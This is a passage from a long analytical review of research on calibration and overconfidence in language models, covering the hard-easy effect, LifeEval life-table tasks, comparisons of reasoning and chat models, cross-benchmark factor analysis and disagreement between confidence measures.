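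A question set can also be easy for one model and hard for another. Four models solved at least 95% of the logic puzzles, and their overconfidence ranged from −15 to +4 points. The other seven solved between 29% and 45% and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points.

Reading 1, that models are overconfident in every task, holds for only one of the eleven models, the small Llama 3.1 8B, which was overconfident on all six sets. GPT-o3 was underconfident on all four sets of ordinary test questions and was never overconfident by more than two points.

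### Varying only the difficulty

The question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't show which of these affects the models' overconfidence. LifeEval uses the same basic question throughout. In one example, the model is told that an American man has lived to at least 25, guesses his age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other versions allow an error of 1, 10 or 20 years, or change the person's sex and minimum age.

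No real person is involved, so the researchers calculate the true probability from US government life tables. These give the chance qᵢ that someone who reaches age i will die at that age. If the model guesses age k and the allowed error is r years, the probability that it is right is

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over the ages i = k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that a person of the given minimum age survives to age i. Suppose the chance of dying is 20% at age 90, 25% at 91 and 30% at 92. For someone who has reached 90, a guess of 91 with an allowed error of one year has a probability of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58. A model that stated 70% would be overconfident by 12 points.

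The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the models reached 53% to 55% accuracy, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 48%. Differences in accuracy therefore explain little of the difference in overconfidence between models.

On the hardest version of the task, where the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% but the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. On the easiest version, which allowed an error of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points.

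### One rule that produces both errors

A straight line through those two results has a slope of (80.5 − 34.2) / (92.0 − 9.6), or about 0.56. In percentages, its equation is

confidence = 28.8 + 0.562 × accuracy

Confidence is roughly 28.8 + 0.562 × accuracy, with both in percent, so it rises by less than six points when accuracy rises by ten. The two are equal at about 66%. This line predicts overconfidence below that accuracy and underconfidence above it. For example, it predicts 46% confidence at 30% accuracy, which is 16 points too high, and 79% confidence at 90% accuracy, which is 11 points too low. The line is only a rough summary, since it uses the two extreme versions and averages over all the models.

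The models were underconfident on easy questions, which contradicts reading 1, but the result still partly supports the idea that overconfidence is one trait. A model whose confidence responds too little to difficulty will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so the two errors don't need separate causes. This weak response to difficulty could be the common cause in reading 3.

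Under the same rule, a chatbot would be overconfident on all three tasks in *GIScholarBench* if they were hard for it, even if it were underconfident on easier ones.

However, the same line doesn't fit every question set. It predicts underconfidence of 13 points on both the reading questions and science trivia. The models were underconfident by 12 points on the reading questions, close to the prediction, but by only 5 on science trivia. For true-or-false trivia, the line predicts underconfidence of 7 points, but the models were overconfident by 10. For logic puzzles, it predicts overconfidence of only 3 points, but they were overconfident by 25. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model is overconfident.

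The trivia result may partly reflect the questions themselves. Eight of the eleven models scored between 83% and 86% on BoolQ, which could mean that some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Well-informed models would then look overconfident. The problem with HaluEval is that its prompt presented the supplied answers as the models' own, and as described earlier, models tend to be more confident in answers presented that way.

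### Is it regression to the mean?

Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect. Suppose a model answers half the questions in a test with 90% accuracy and the other half with 50% accuracy, but can't tell which are which. Its best estimate for every question is 70%, which is perfectly calibrated because 70% of its answers are right. But if researchers sort the questions by difficulty, they will find the model overconfident by 20 points on the hard half and underconfident by 20 on the easy half. On this view, the effect comes from a model's imperfect information about difficulty, not from a bias towards certainty.

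A related statistical artefact can arise when researchers use the same answers to measure difficulty and accuracy. Questions that a model got wrong by bad luck then end up in the hard group, which makes the model look more overconfident on hard questions. LifeEval avoids this because its measure of difficulty comes from the life tables.

Regression to the mean probably isn't the whole explanation. In the example, the errors cancel out and the model is calibrated on average. On LifeEval, however, the models were overconfident by an average of 7 points, and the line crosses perfect calibration at 66%, above their average accuracy of 53%. The models also had less reason to misjudge difficulty, since the prompt stated the allowed error. Michael and colleagues add that a fallible judge can lack relevant knowledge without realizing it. Still, the models could be regressing towards their accuracy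 on more typical questions, which may well be higher than 53%.

Models seem to have some information about difficulty that their confidence doesn't fully reflect. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) rated competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that got them wrong. They reworded each problem in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. Disagreement correlated with difficulty at 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 0.24 to 0.26 for a measure based on token probabilities. But a model that answers only once has no other answers to compare.

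### Reasoning and chat models

Michael and colleagues measured the hard-easy effect for each model by fitting a line relating overconfidence on LifeEval to difficulty, defined as one minus the best achievable probability. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence is the same at every difficulty. For a model that guesses as well as possible, a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

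| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |

The chat models account for all the average overconfidence on LifeEval. Their slopes ranged from 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to almost 1 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest slope among the reasoning models, at 0.05.

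Some reasoning models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. The researchers had another model check for this, and it found that 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from GPT-o3 clearly used specific values from the tables. Among replies with no such evidence, the slopes were almost unchanged, at 0.197 and 0.728, but at most 45 of these replies came from each of those three models. The two Claude reasoning models provide better evidence, with slopes of 0.18 and 0.26 from several hundred replies each.

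Good calibration on LifeEval didn't carry over to the logic puzzles. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was underconfident by about 1 point on LifeEval and overconfident by 39 points on the puzzles. One possible reason is that a LifeEval prompt makes its difficulty obvious, while a logic puzzle doesn't show how likely a model is to make a mistake. Larger reasoning budgets don't always help, and in an earlier experiment described in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), they made models more overconfident.

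### Asking for confidence before the answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at three levels, from high school to expert. They too found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's. The human data came from Moore and Healy's experiments, which used different questions, so the comparison is approximate.

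The researchers suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging how likely it is to be right. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, a model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly. It answers them in response to a separate prompt. The table shows ECE, in percentage points, for this method and two others. In one, the model gives an answer and a confidence level together. In the other, it responds to a quiz prompt with ten answers and an estimated score.

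| Test | Answer and confidence together | Quiz | Answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert chemistry | 48.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, expert chemistry | 51.8 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, college biology | 1.4 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, college biology | 4.2 | 7.9 | 17.1 |

For GPT-4o, more than half of the improvement in expert chemistry came from estimating a score for the whole quiz, while for Claude, all of it came from separating the estimate from the answers. The method made calibration worse on the two biology tests, where the models were right about 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it can cause underconfidence on easy tasks.

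This suggests that the method often lowers confidence in general without making it respond more to difficulty. On the LifeEval line, that would mean a starting value below 28.8 but not necessarily a steeper slope. Xu and colleagues found a clearly steeper slope only for GPT-4o. On 100 hard factual questions, the method reduced GPT-4o's average confidence from 87% to 25%, but it was right 36% of the time, so it was underconfident by 11 points. The reported ECE is 6 points, but it can't be smaller than this gap if both come from the same answers.

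Asking models to estimate their probability of success before they attempt a task doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model was overconfident when it made these estimates for 1,140 programming tasks.

### Chatbots and people on five tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots and people the same five tasks. Both groups predicted the winners of American football games and Oscars, identified sketches, and took two quizzes, one on general trivia and one on life at an unnamed university. After each task, they estimated how many answers they had got right. The table shows overconfidence in percentage points, calculated from the average estimates and scores.

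| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini (formerly Bard) | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | −2 | +1 | +9 | – | – |
| Oscars | +7 | +7 | 0 | – | – |
| Sketches | +2 | +18 | +67 | – | – |
| Trivia | −8 | +15 | +30 | −5 | +2 |
| University life | +4 | +22 | +12 | +3 | +11 |

The researchers used newer versions of some chatbots in later tasks, so differences between rows don't come only from the tasks. Still, the results on the two quizzes fit the hard-easy effect well. Each chatbot was more overconfident on the quiz it found harder, which was trivia for Gemini and university life for the other three. ChatGPT was right 63% of the time on trivia and 54% on university life, but its estimates were almost the same, at 78% and 76%. In an extreme case, Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average but estimated that it had identified 14.

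Difficulty explains the human results less well. People were right 52% of the time on both quizzes, barely better than guessing, but were underconfident on one and overconfident on the other.

Cash and colleagues also asked for estimates before the last three tasks. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the study, Bittel writes that only people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. But in Cash and colleagues' paper, Claude Haiku's estimates became more accurate after both quizzes, and Claude Sonnet's after the trivia quiz, while people's estimates didn't significantly improve on trivia.

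### Calibration error on harder science questions

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 models on science and mathematics questions, from simple recall to expert problems. When the models chose an option by its letter, the expected calibration error (ECE) of their token confidence was much higher on multi-step reasoning tasks than on factual recall.

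Many of the models trained to follow instructions gave nearly all the probability to one letter, whatever the question. The ECE of such a model rises with difficulty because its accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same. If it is 99% confident in every answer, its ECE is 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time and 0.59 when it is right 40% of the time. It can hardly ever be underconfident, because its accuracy would have to exceed 99%.

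Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options in their working and kept more varied token confidence, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral narrowed to one option early. Müller and colleagues think differences in training most likely explain this but couldn't test it. A second experiment, which used long answers, measured confidence as the share of repeated attempts that reached the same conclusion. This share was well calibrated even on the hardest questions, so harder tasks don't increase calibration error on every measure.

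### Differences within a benchmark

A single benchmark can contain both kinds of error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for groups of similar questions on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident, without deciding in advance what the groups should be. For each question x, they wanted to estimate

δ(x) = P(correct | x) − confidence(x)

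where a negative value means overconfidence. One answer says little about this, because it is either right or wrong. They therefore averaged the differences over similar questions and trained a small neural network to decide which questions to treat as similar. The training favoured groupings whose averages were far from zero, so that opposite errors wouldn't cancel. It also penalised very small groups, which would mostly reflect chance. They then checked the groups on new questions.

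The tests covered 12 models on four datasets, or 48 combinations. In 18 of these, calibration error in the overconfident or underconfident region, whichever was worse, was at least 0.06 higher than in the dataset as a whole. That region contained 41% of the test questions on average, so the larger error wasn't limited to a few questions. In other combinations, the models were overconfident to a similar degree across the whole dataset.

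This makes it harder to speak of a model's overconfidence on a task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't explain what causes the regions, which might differ in how hard their questions are or in some other way. They also studied token confidence in base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, so the same regions may not appear in the confidence that chatbots state to users.

### Results from 2026

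Recent experiments also find more overconfidence on harder tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on standard and hard sets of tasks. Every model was more overconfident on the hard set, and average overconfidence rose from about 20 to 42 points. Only the Claude model was underconfident on the standard set, by less than 3 points.

Accuracy doesn't fully determine a model's calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was right 58% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 55%, but their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.17 and 0.34. The more accurate Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an ECE below 0.09.

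Models may recognise only extreme difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and asked them to rate the difficulty of each task. They could identify the hardest tasks, but their other ratings had little relation to their success. Adding misleading information to a problem did the most damage when the model had rated the problem easy.

A newer model had some ability to predict its own success on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its probabilities predicted moderately well which conjectures it would settle (AUC 0.71), though they may have been too high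 on average.

In Sánchez's test with financial documents, the confidence of a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, barely fell when the task got harder. When the folder held only the relevant documents, the model stated 98.5% confidence on average and was right 83% of the time. Adding irrelevant documents reduced its accuracy by about 4 points but its confidence by less than 1, so its overconfidence grew from about 16 to 19 points. That change is small, and the test was short. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated without the extra documents and mildly overconfident with them.

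## Whether a model's confidence level stays the same across benchmarks

In several of these experiments, accuracy fell on harder tasks but confidence hardly changed. One explanation is that each model has a typical level of confidence, whatever the task. Psychologists have found something similar in people, whose confidence is more stable across tasks than their overconfidence. Some language models seem consistently more willing than others to say they can answer a question or to stand by an answer. It is less clear whether they are also consistently more overconfident.

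Overconfidence can vary even when confidence is steady. On the ordinary test questions used by Michael and colleagues, accuracy varied much more than confidence, so overconfidence varied too. A model can also have a typical confidence level that doesn't help identify which of its answers are correct. In Lee's authorship task, average confidence differed reliably between models. But for five of the six, confidence in a match was either unrelated to whether the match was correct or tended to be lower when it was correct, so their confidence figures mainly reflected which model had given them.

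### Twenty models and six benchmarks

Moran and Whiting asked 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. Three of these mostly test knowledge or reading: SQuAD (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and LegalBench (contracts). The others are MATH (competition mathematics), Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and SciCode (scientific programming).

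Each model judged, with only a yes or no, whether it could answer a question correctly without some helpful material, such as the Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. In the main version, the model saw the question without the material. In a second version, used for every benchmark except LegalBench, the model was told that it had answered correctly with the material. The researchers also recorded which questions each model got right.

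### Separating difficulty from willingness to say yes

Suppose model A says yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B to 40. The two models may rank the questions by difficulty in the same way, with B more cautious, or they may rank them differently. The overlap between their answers helps to distinguish these cases. All 40 of B's yeses will be among A's 80 if the rankings match perfectly, but only about 32 will be if the rankings are unrelated.

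An ordinary correlation doesn't handle this well. Even with a perfect overlap of 40, the correlation between the two sets of answers is only 0.41, because the models say yes at different rates. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation.

1. Assume that each model has a hidden score for every question, showing how answerable the question seems, and that these scores follow a bell curve. The model says yes when the score is above its threshold.
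2. Work out each threshold from the model's yes-rate, which is the share of questions it says yes to. A's threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below the average score, because 80% of a bell curve lies above that point. B's is 0.25 standard deviations above the average.
3. Find the correlation between the two models' hidden scores that would produce the observed overlap. An overlap of 40 gives a correlation of 1, and an overlap of 32 gives 0.
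4. Repeat this for every pair of models, then use factor analysis to find how much of the variation in the hidden scores a single common factor can account for.

One dominant factor would mean that the models rank the questions similarly by difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled each model's answers across the questions 100 times and repeated the analysis. The table shows the share of variation that the two largest factors explained in the main version.

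| Benchmark | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% |
| MATH | 25% | 12% |

The largest factor was well above the chance level on SQuAD and MMLU-Pro. Moran and Whiting describe legal questions the same way, but LegalBench had two leading factors of similar size, both above chance. They point out that a second factor can look larger than it is when some models say yes to almost everything or almost nothing.

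The results for mathematics and code were less orderly. Many factors were close to the chance level, and for SciCode and Omni-MATH some accounted for a negative share of the variation, which is impossible if the bell-curve assumption holds. Moran and Whiting therefore treat the factor analysis for the three mathematics and code benchmarks as exploratory.

The models' shared sense of difficulty was only partly accurate. On SQuAD, the main factor in their confidence correlated at 0.59 with the main factor in their actual results. The correlation fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed or nearly all had the same result. The models recognised very easy and very hard questions but were much worse at ordering the rest by difficulty.

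### Relative confidence and relative performance

If a model's confidence reflects its own strengths, the model should do better than another on questions where it predicts it will succeed and the other predicts it will fail. Moran and Whiting tested this for every pair of models with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. When they compared only models with similar accuracy, these weak relationships disappeared on SQuAD and Omni-MATH but not on MATH.

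The MATH result had another explanation. Models trained to reason often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, so their yes-or-no answers reflected the outcome of an attempt. The relationship was clearest in pairs where only one model had this training, with a median of 0.129. It was not significant when both models or neither had it.

A model's own judgement was also usually less informative than the average judgement of all the models. The researchers asked selected models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yeses to predict whether they would be right. In six of seven comparisons, the average of one judgement from each model predicted this better. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, that average had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the model's own repeated judgements.

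On knowledge questions, the models differed mainly in their thresholds for answering yes. A confidence trait would most likely appear in those thresholds.

### The result closest to a trait

Models that said yes often in one condition tended to do so in others. Moran and Whiting compared yes-rates across five conditions and found a median correlation of about 0.5. The Gemini family had the highest rates, and they called it "consistently the most overconfident". They suggest that how a model expresses confidence may be a general policy that further training could change.

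The five conditions cover only two benchmarks, with three using MATH and two using SQuAD. Four of the ten pairs of conditions therefore compare a benchmark with itself. If those four had the highest correlations, the median of 0.5 would be the average of the two highest correlations between MATH and SQuAD, and the other four MATH-SQuAD correlations could be much lower. The number of models is also small. With 20 independent models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, and models from the same family aren't independent.

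A yes-rate also differs from an average probability. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and would give that probability if asked. If it is instead asked whether it will answer correctly, it can reasonably answer yes every time, since success is more likely than failure. Its yes-rate is then 100% and its accuracy 60%, even though its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

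The correlation of 0.5 is between confidence levels, without subtracting accuracy, so a model may say yes more often because it can answer more questions. On MATH, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best on a measure that rewards a model for saying yes when it can solve a problem and penalises it for saying yes when it can't. Moran and Whiting attribute Gemini's top score to overconfidence among the other models, so a high yes-rate doesn't show that a model is more overconfident than the others.

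### What this implies for reading 2

Reading 2 holds that the models most overconfident in one task are also the most overconfident in others. To see what the 0.5 implies for it, let C be a model's yes-rate and A its accuracy, and treat C − A as its overconfidence. Suppose that yes-rates are unrelated to accuracy across models, and that each varies by the same amount on both benchmarks. Then

corr(C₁ − A₁, C₂ − A₂) = (s꜀² × r꜀ + sₐ² × rₐ) / (s꜀² + sₐ²)

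where r꜀ and rₐ are the correlations of yes-rates and of accuracy between the benchmarks, and s꜀ and sₐ are the standard deviations of yes-rates and accuracy across models. The correlation of overconfidence is therefore a weighted average of the other two. If yes-rates and accuracy vary equally and r꜀ is 0.5, it is 0.65 when accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 between benchmarks, and 0.25 when accuracy has none.

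Overconfidence is likely to correlate positively across benchmarks, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. As noted earlier, some of that correlation would come from models that are weak at everything. Among models with the same accuracy, that part disappears and the correlation of overconfidence equals r꜀. If r꜀ were still about 0.5 for such models, reading 2 would have real support.

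The assumption that confidence is unrelated to accuracy is only approximately true. Moran and Whiting found only a weak correlation between them, but if accurate models were somewhat more confident, the correlation of overconfidence would usually be lower. Moran and Whiting have yes-rates and accuracy for all six benchmarks, so they could test this directly by subtracting one from the other and comparing models of similar accuracy. Until someone does, the result supports reading 2 only indirectly.

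How models respond to failure seems to depend on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, some models, particularly Claude models, became much less overconfident after they saw a record of their past successes and failures. In a separate experiment with multi-step tasks, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. A ranking of models by overconfidence could therefore change once they receive feedback.

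### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) covers more varied tasks. It tested 20 models on 524 questions in six domains, including learning invented categories, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and comparing quantities. In five of the domains, the model answered each question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. In the sixth, it chose beforehand whether to answer directly, ask for a hint and answer for half the credit, or decline.

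The share of answers that a model keeps is a measure of its confidence level, much like a yes-rate. To measure whether it withdraws the right answers, Cacioli used

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

If a model withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, its withdraw delta is +30 points. A model that keeps everything or withdraws everything has a delta of zero.

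Confidence levels were stable across domains for all four Gemini models and one Qwen model, which kept nearly all their answers in every domain and almost always answered directly when given the choice. This fits the high yes-rates that Moran and Whiting found for Gemini. But the Gemini models were also very accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers on average, and its accuracy averaged 94% over the four domains with a plain accuracy score. Its confidence level was therefore only slightly too high overall, even though it did not distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

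DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite, withdrawing 91% to 99% of its answers across the five domains, even though it got every question right in four of them. This extreme underconfidence was stable across tasks. But on the life-expectancy questions described earlier, its stated probabilities followed the difficulty closely, so it may have been reacting to the offer to withdraw an answer. Cacioli accepts that asking models whether to withdraw answers may partly measure response style.

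The withdraw delta was less stable. Cacioli sorted the 20 models into those that keep nearly everything, those that withdraw nearly everything and those that withdraw selectively, and 12 of them changed groups across the six domains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of +8 points on learning and +93 on comparing quantities. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had a delta of zero on a test of calibration and +59 on social reasoning.

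Some of these differences rest on very few errors, so they are weaker evidence that self-monitoring is specific to a domain than they appear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 97.7% of the 88 questions about quantities correctly, so its delta of +93 depends on two wrong answers. GLM-5 made only five errors on social reasoning. Each model answered each question only once, and moving the profile cut-offs by five points would reclassify 9 or 10 of the 20 models.

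Cacioli reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.54 across the six domains. Alpha measures how consistently a set of scores ranks the models. By the formula given earlier for the reliability of an average, an alpha of 0.54 over six domains implies an average correlation of about 0.16 between any two. Correlations for overestimation in people are similarly weak, but some domains here have so few errors that noise could account for much of the weakness.

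Cacioli also describes the rankings by accuracy and by withdraw delta as largely inverted, meaning that more accurate models are worse at recognising their errors. But the correlation between the two in the same paper is 0.16, which indicates almost no relationship. Cacioli supports the claim with an inverted ranking from another Cacioli study, on token confidence, but withdrew that finding in a later version of the study.

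### The problem with M-ratio

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), the token-confidence study, tested four small open models on factual questions. Its first version relied on the M-ratio, which psychologists use to separate self-monitoring from skill at the task.

The M-ratio comes from signal detection theory, which was developed for experiments with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In this theory, d′ measures how well someone tells the two kinds of item apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A value of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all of the information behind the answers. If d′ is 2.0 and meta-d′ is 1.6, the M-ratio is 0.8, so the ratings reflect only part of that information.

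Open factual questions don't offer two fixed answers, so they have no d′ of this kind. The first version of the study used "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of item and the model's confidence as the rating, so it calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness. In a notice added to the revised paper, Cacioli explains that the M-ratio was therefore "pinned near 1 by construction". The small remaining differences came from whether confidence varied more on right answers or on wrong ones. The models' rankings on the M-ratio and on this difference in spread correlated at 0.95.

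The error affects a July 2026 survey in which Liu and colleagues ask whether self-monitoring in language models is general or differs between domains. The only evidence they cite for domain-specificity is Cacioli's study, and they describe M-ratio results from a version that Cacioli has since replaced. Their conclusion may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

### Domain differences after the correction

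Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure that doesn't need two fixed answers:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before its confidence is known, and I(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the opening example of ten answers, three of the five answers at 90% confidence and two of the five at 30% were right, so the value is only 0.03. Like AUC, it measures discrimination, and it would be 1 if confidence separated right from wrong answers perfectly.

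A later revision also corrected the grading, which had marked too many right answers wrong, especially those of the most verbose model. The reported inverse link between accuracy and how informative the confidence was then weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on the other set. The table gives the corrected trivia results by subject.

| Subject | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
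|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.331 | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.275 |
| Arts and literature | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.191 |
| Sports | 0.269 | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| History and politics | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.284 | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.256 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.079 |

Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models, which supports Cacioli's conclusion that self-monitoring depends on the domain. But the models rank similarly in every subject, with Gemma always last and one of the two Llama models always first. A model's discrimination can therefore vary by subject and still stay fairly stable relative to other models, just as overconfidence can vary by task without changing how models rank.

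Four small models are too few to establish this ranking, and the subjects all come from one trivia collection with one question format. The corrected grader also still makes mistakes, as people in a check across seven models judged that 18% of the answers it rejected were right.

There is some evidence of a larger divide between recalling facts and working out answers. Moran and Whiting trained simple classifiers to predict errors from the explanations that models wrote when judging whether they could answer, using features such as length and hedging words. Classifiers trained on one of the two mathematics benchmarks predicted errors on the other with some success (AUCs of 0.64 and 0.68), but classifiers transferred between mathematics and the knowledge benchmarks did no better than chance. The wording that accompanies likely errors therefore differs between the two kinds of task, although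 a more powerful classifier might find signs of error common to both.

### Whether the task explains the difference

A model's discrimination may differ between domains partly because it does some tasks better than others. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* tested this with three tasks that have two fixed answers, so the M-ratio applies. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed the word "the". The models rated their confidence after each sentence, with 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task.

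AUC differed significantly between tasks for all three models, but this may not mean that their self-monitoring did. AUC correlated at 0.9 with d′, so confidence separated right from wrong answers best on the tasks the models performed best on. The M-ratio, which adjusts for task performance, did not differ significantly between tasks for GPT-5 or DeepSeek. For Mistral, it differed by 0.13 and 0.20 between the sentiment task and the other two.

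Two of the three models therefore used the information available to them about equally well on all three tasks, as far as the experiment could detect. The same adjustment isn't possible for Cacioli's trivia questions, so the models' confidence may be less informative on science questions because their errors there are harder to recognise, rather than because they monitor themselves less well.

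## Whether different measures of confidence agree

Most of the experiments so far measured confidence in only one way. If overconfidence is a trait of a model, it should appear on any sound measure. But different measures of confidence often disagree in language models, as they do in people.

Wang and colleagues applied 15 methods of estimating confidence to the same factual questions. On questions with one correct answer, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48% of the time, and its average confidence ranged from 48% to 95% depending on the method. Its measured overconfidence therefore ranged from zero to 47 percentage points. The confidence the model stated averaged 95% when it gave the figure along with its answer, but 64% when a second prompt asked about the answer.

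### Asking in different ways

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba on factual and mathematical questions. It measured confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. For that choice, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero.

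If the numbers, labels and choices all reflected one underlying level of confidence, they should have ranked the questions similarly. The researchers decided in advance that this required correlations of at least 0.60. They found correlations of 0.25 between labels and choices, 0.13 between numbers and labels, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

The models' stated confidence also conflicted with their choices to answer or pass. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% confident should therefore always answer. Stated confidence was 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but the models passed on 27% of those questions. Because the stated confidences were mostly near the top of the scale, they could not correlate strongly with anything, but that doesn't explain the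 conflict. Models this small may not have understood the scoring rule.

Stated confidence can also break the rules of probability. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models rated each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. Only one option could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on the measure and on whether the prompt presented the options as the user's answers or the model's own.

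Measures of confidence sometimes agree on the direction of the error but not its size. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recorded stated and token confidence for the same items. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token confidence. Both measures indicated overconfidence, but for Gemma 3 4B the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.50 with token confidence and 0.78 with stated confidence.

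### Reading token confidence after different prompts

In Kim and Kang's experiment, described earlier, token confidence also changed with the text before the answer. The table shows averages over their 20 combinations of model and question set.

| | Stated confidence | Token confidence after a bare question | Token confidence after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | – | 15% | 73% |
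| ECE | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence was the same with both prompts, even though the models went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. AUC rose considerably, so switching prompts changed how the answers ranked by confidence as well as the overall level of confidence.

Kim and Kang tested how the prompt affects comparisons between stated and token confidence. After a bare question, the two measures differed in ECE by an average of 0.304. Switching to the original prompt changed that difference by an average of 0.287, so the choice of prompt mattered almost as much as the choice of measure. For AUC, the change (0.189) was larger than the original difference (0.145). Counting only clear reversals, the better measure switched in 8 of the 20 combinations for each metric.

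Most of the change in AUC came from the instruction. A prompt that asked only for a short guess, without mentioning probability, erased the advantage of stated confidence. One likely reason is that a token probability measures how likely the model is to write particular words next. After a bare question, a model that is sure the answer is Paris might begin with "The capital is", so "Paris" gets a low probability as the first word. An instruction to give only a guess rules out most other wordings. When the models chose an option by its letter, the prompt had much less effect on AUC and never changed which measure had the higher AUC.

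Wording affects stated confidence too. Kim and Kang gave the models two correct forms of the same answer, and confidence was 11 points higher for the form the dataset used as its reference. Confidence was only about 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

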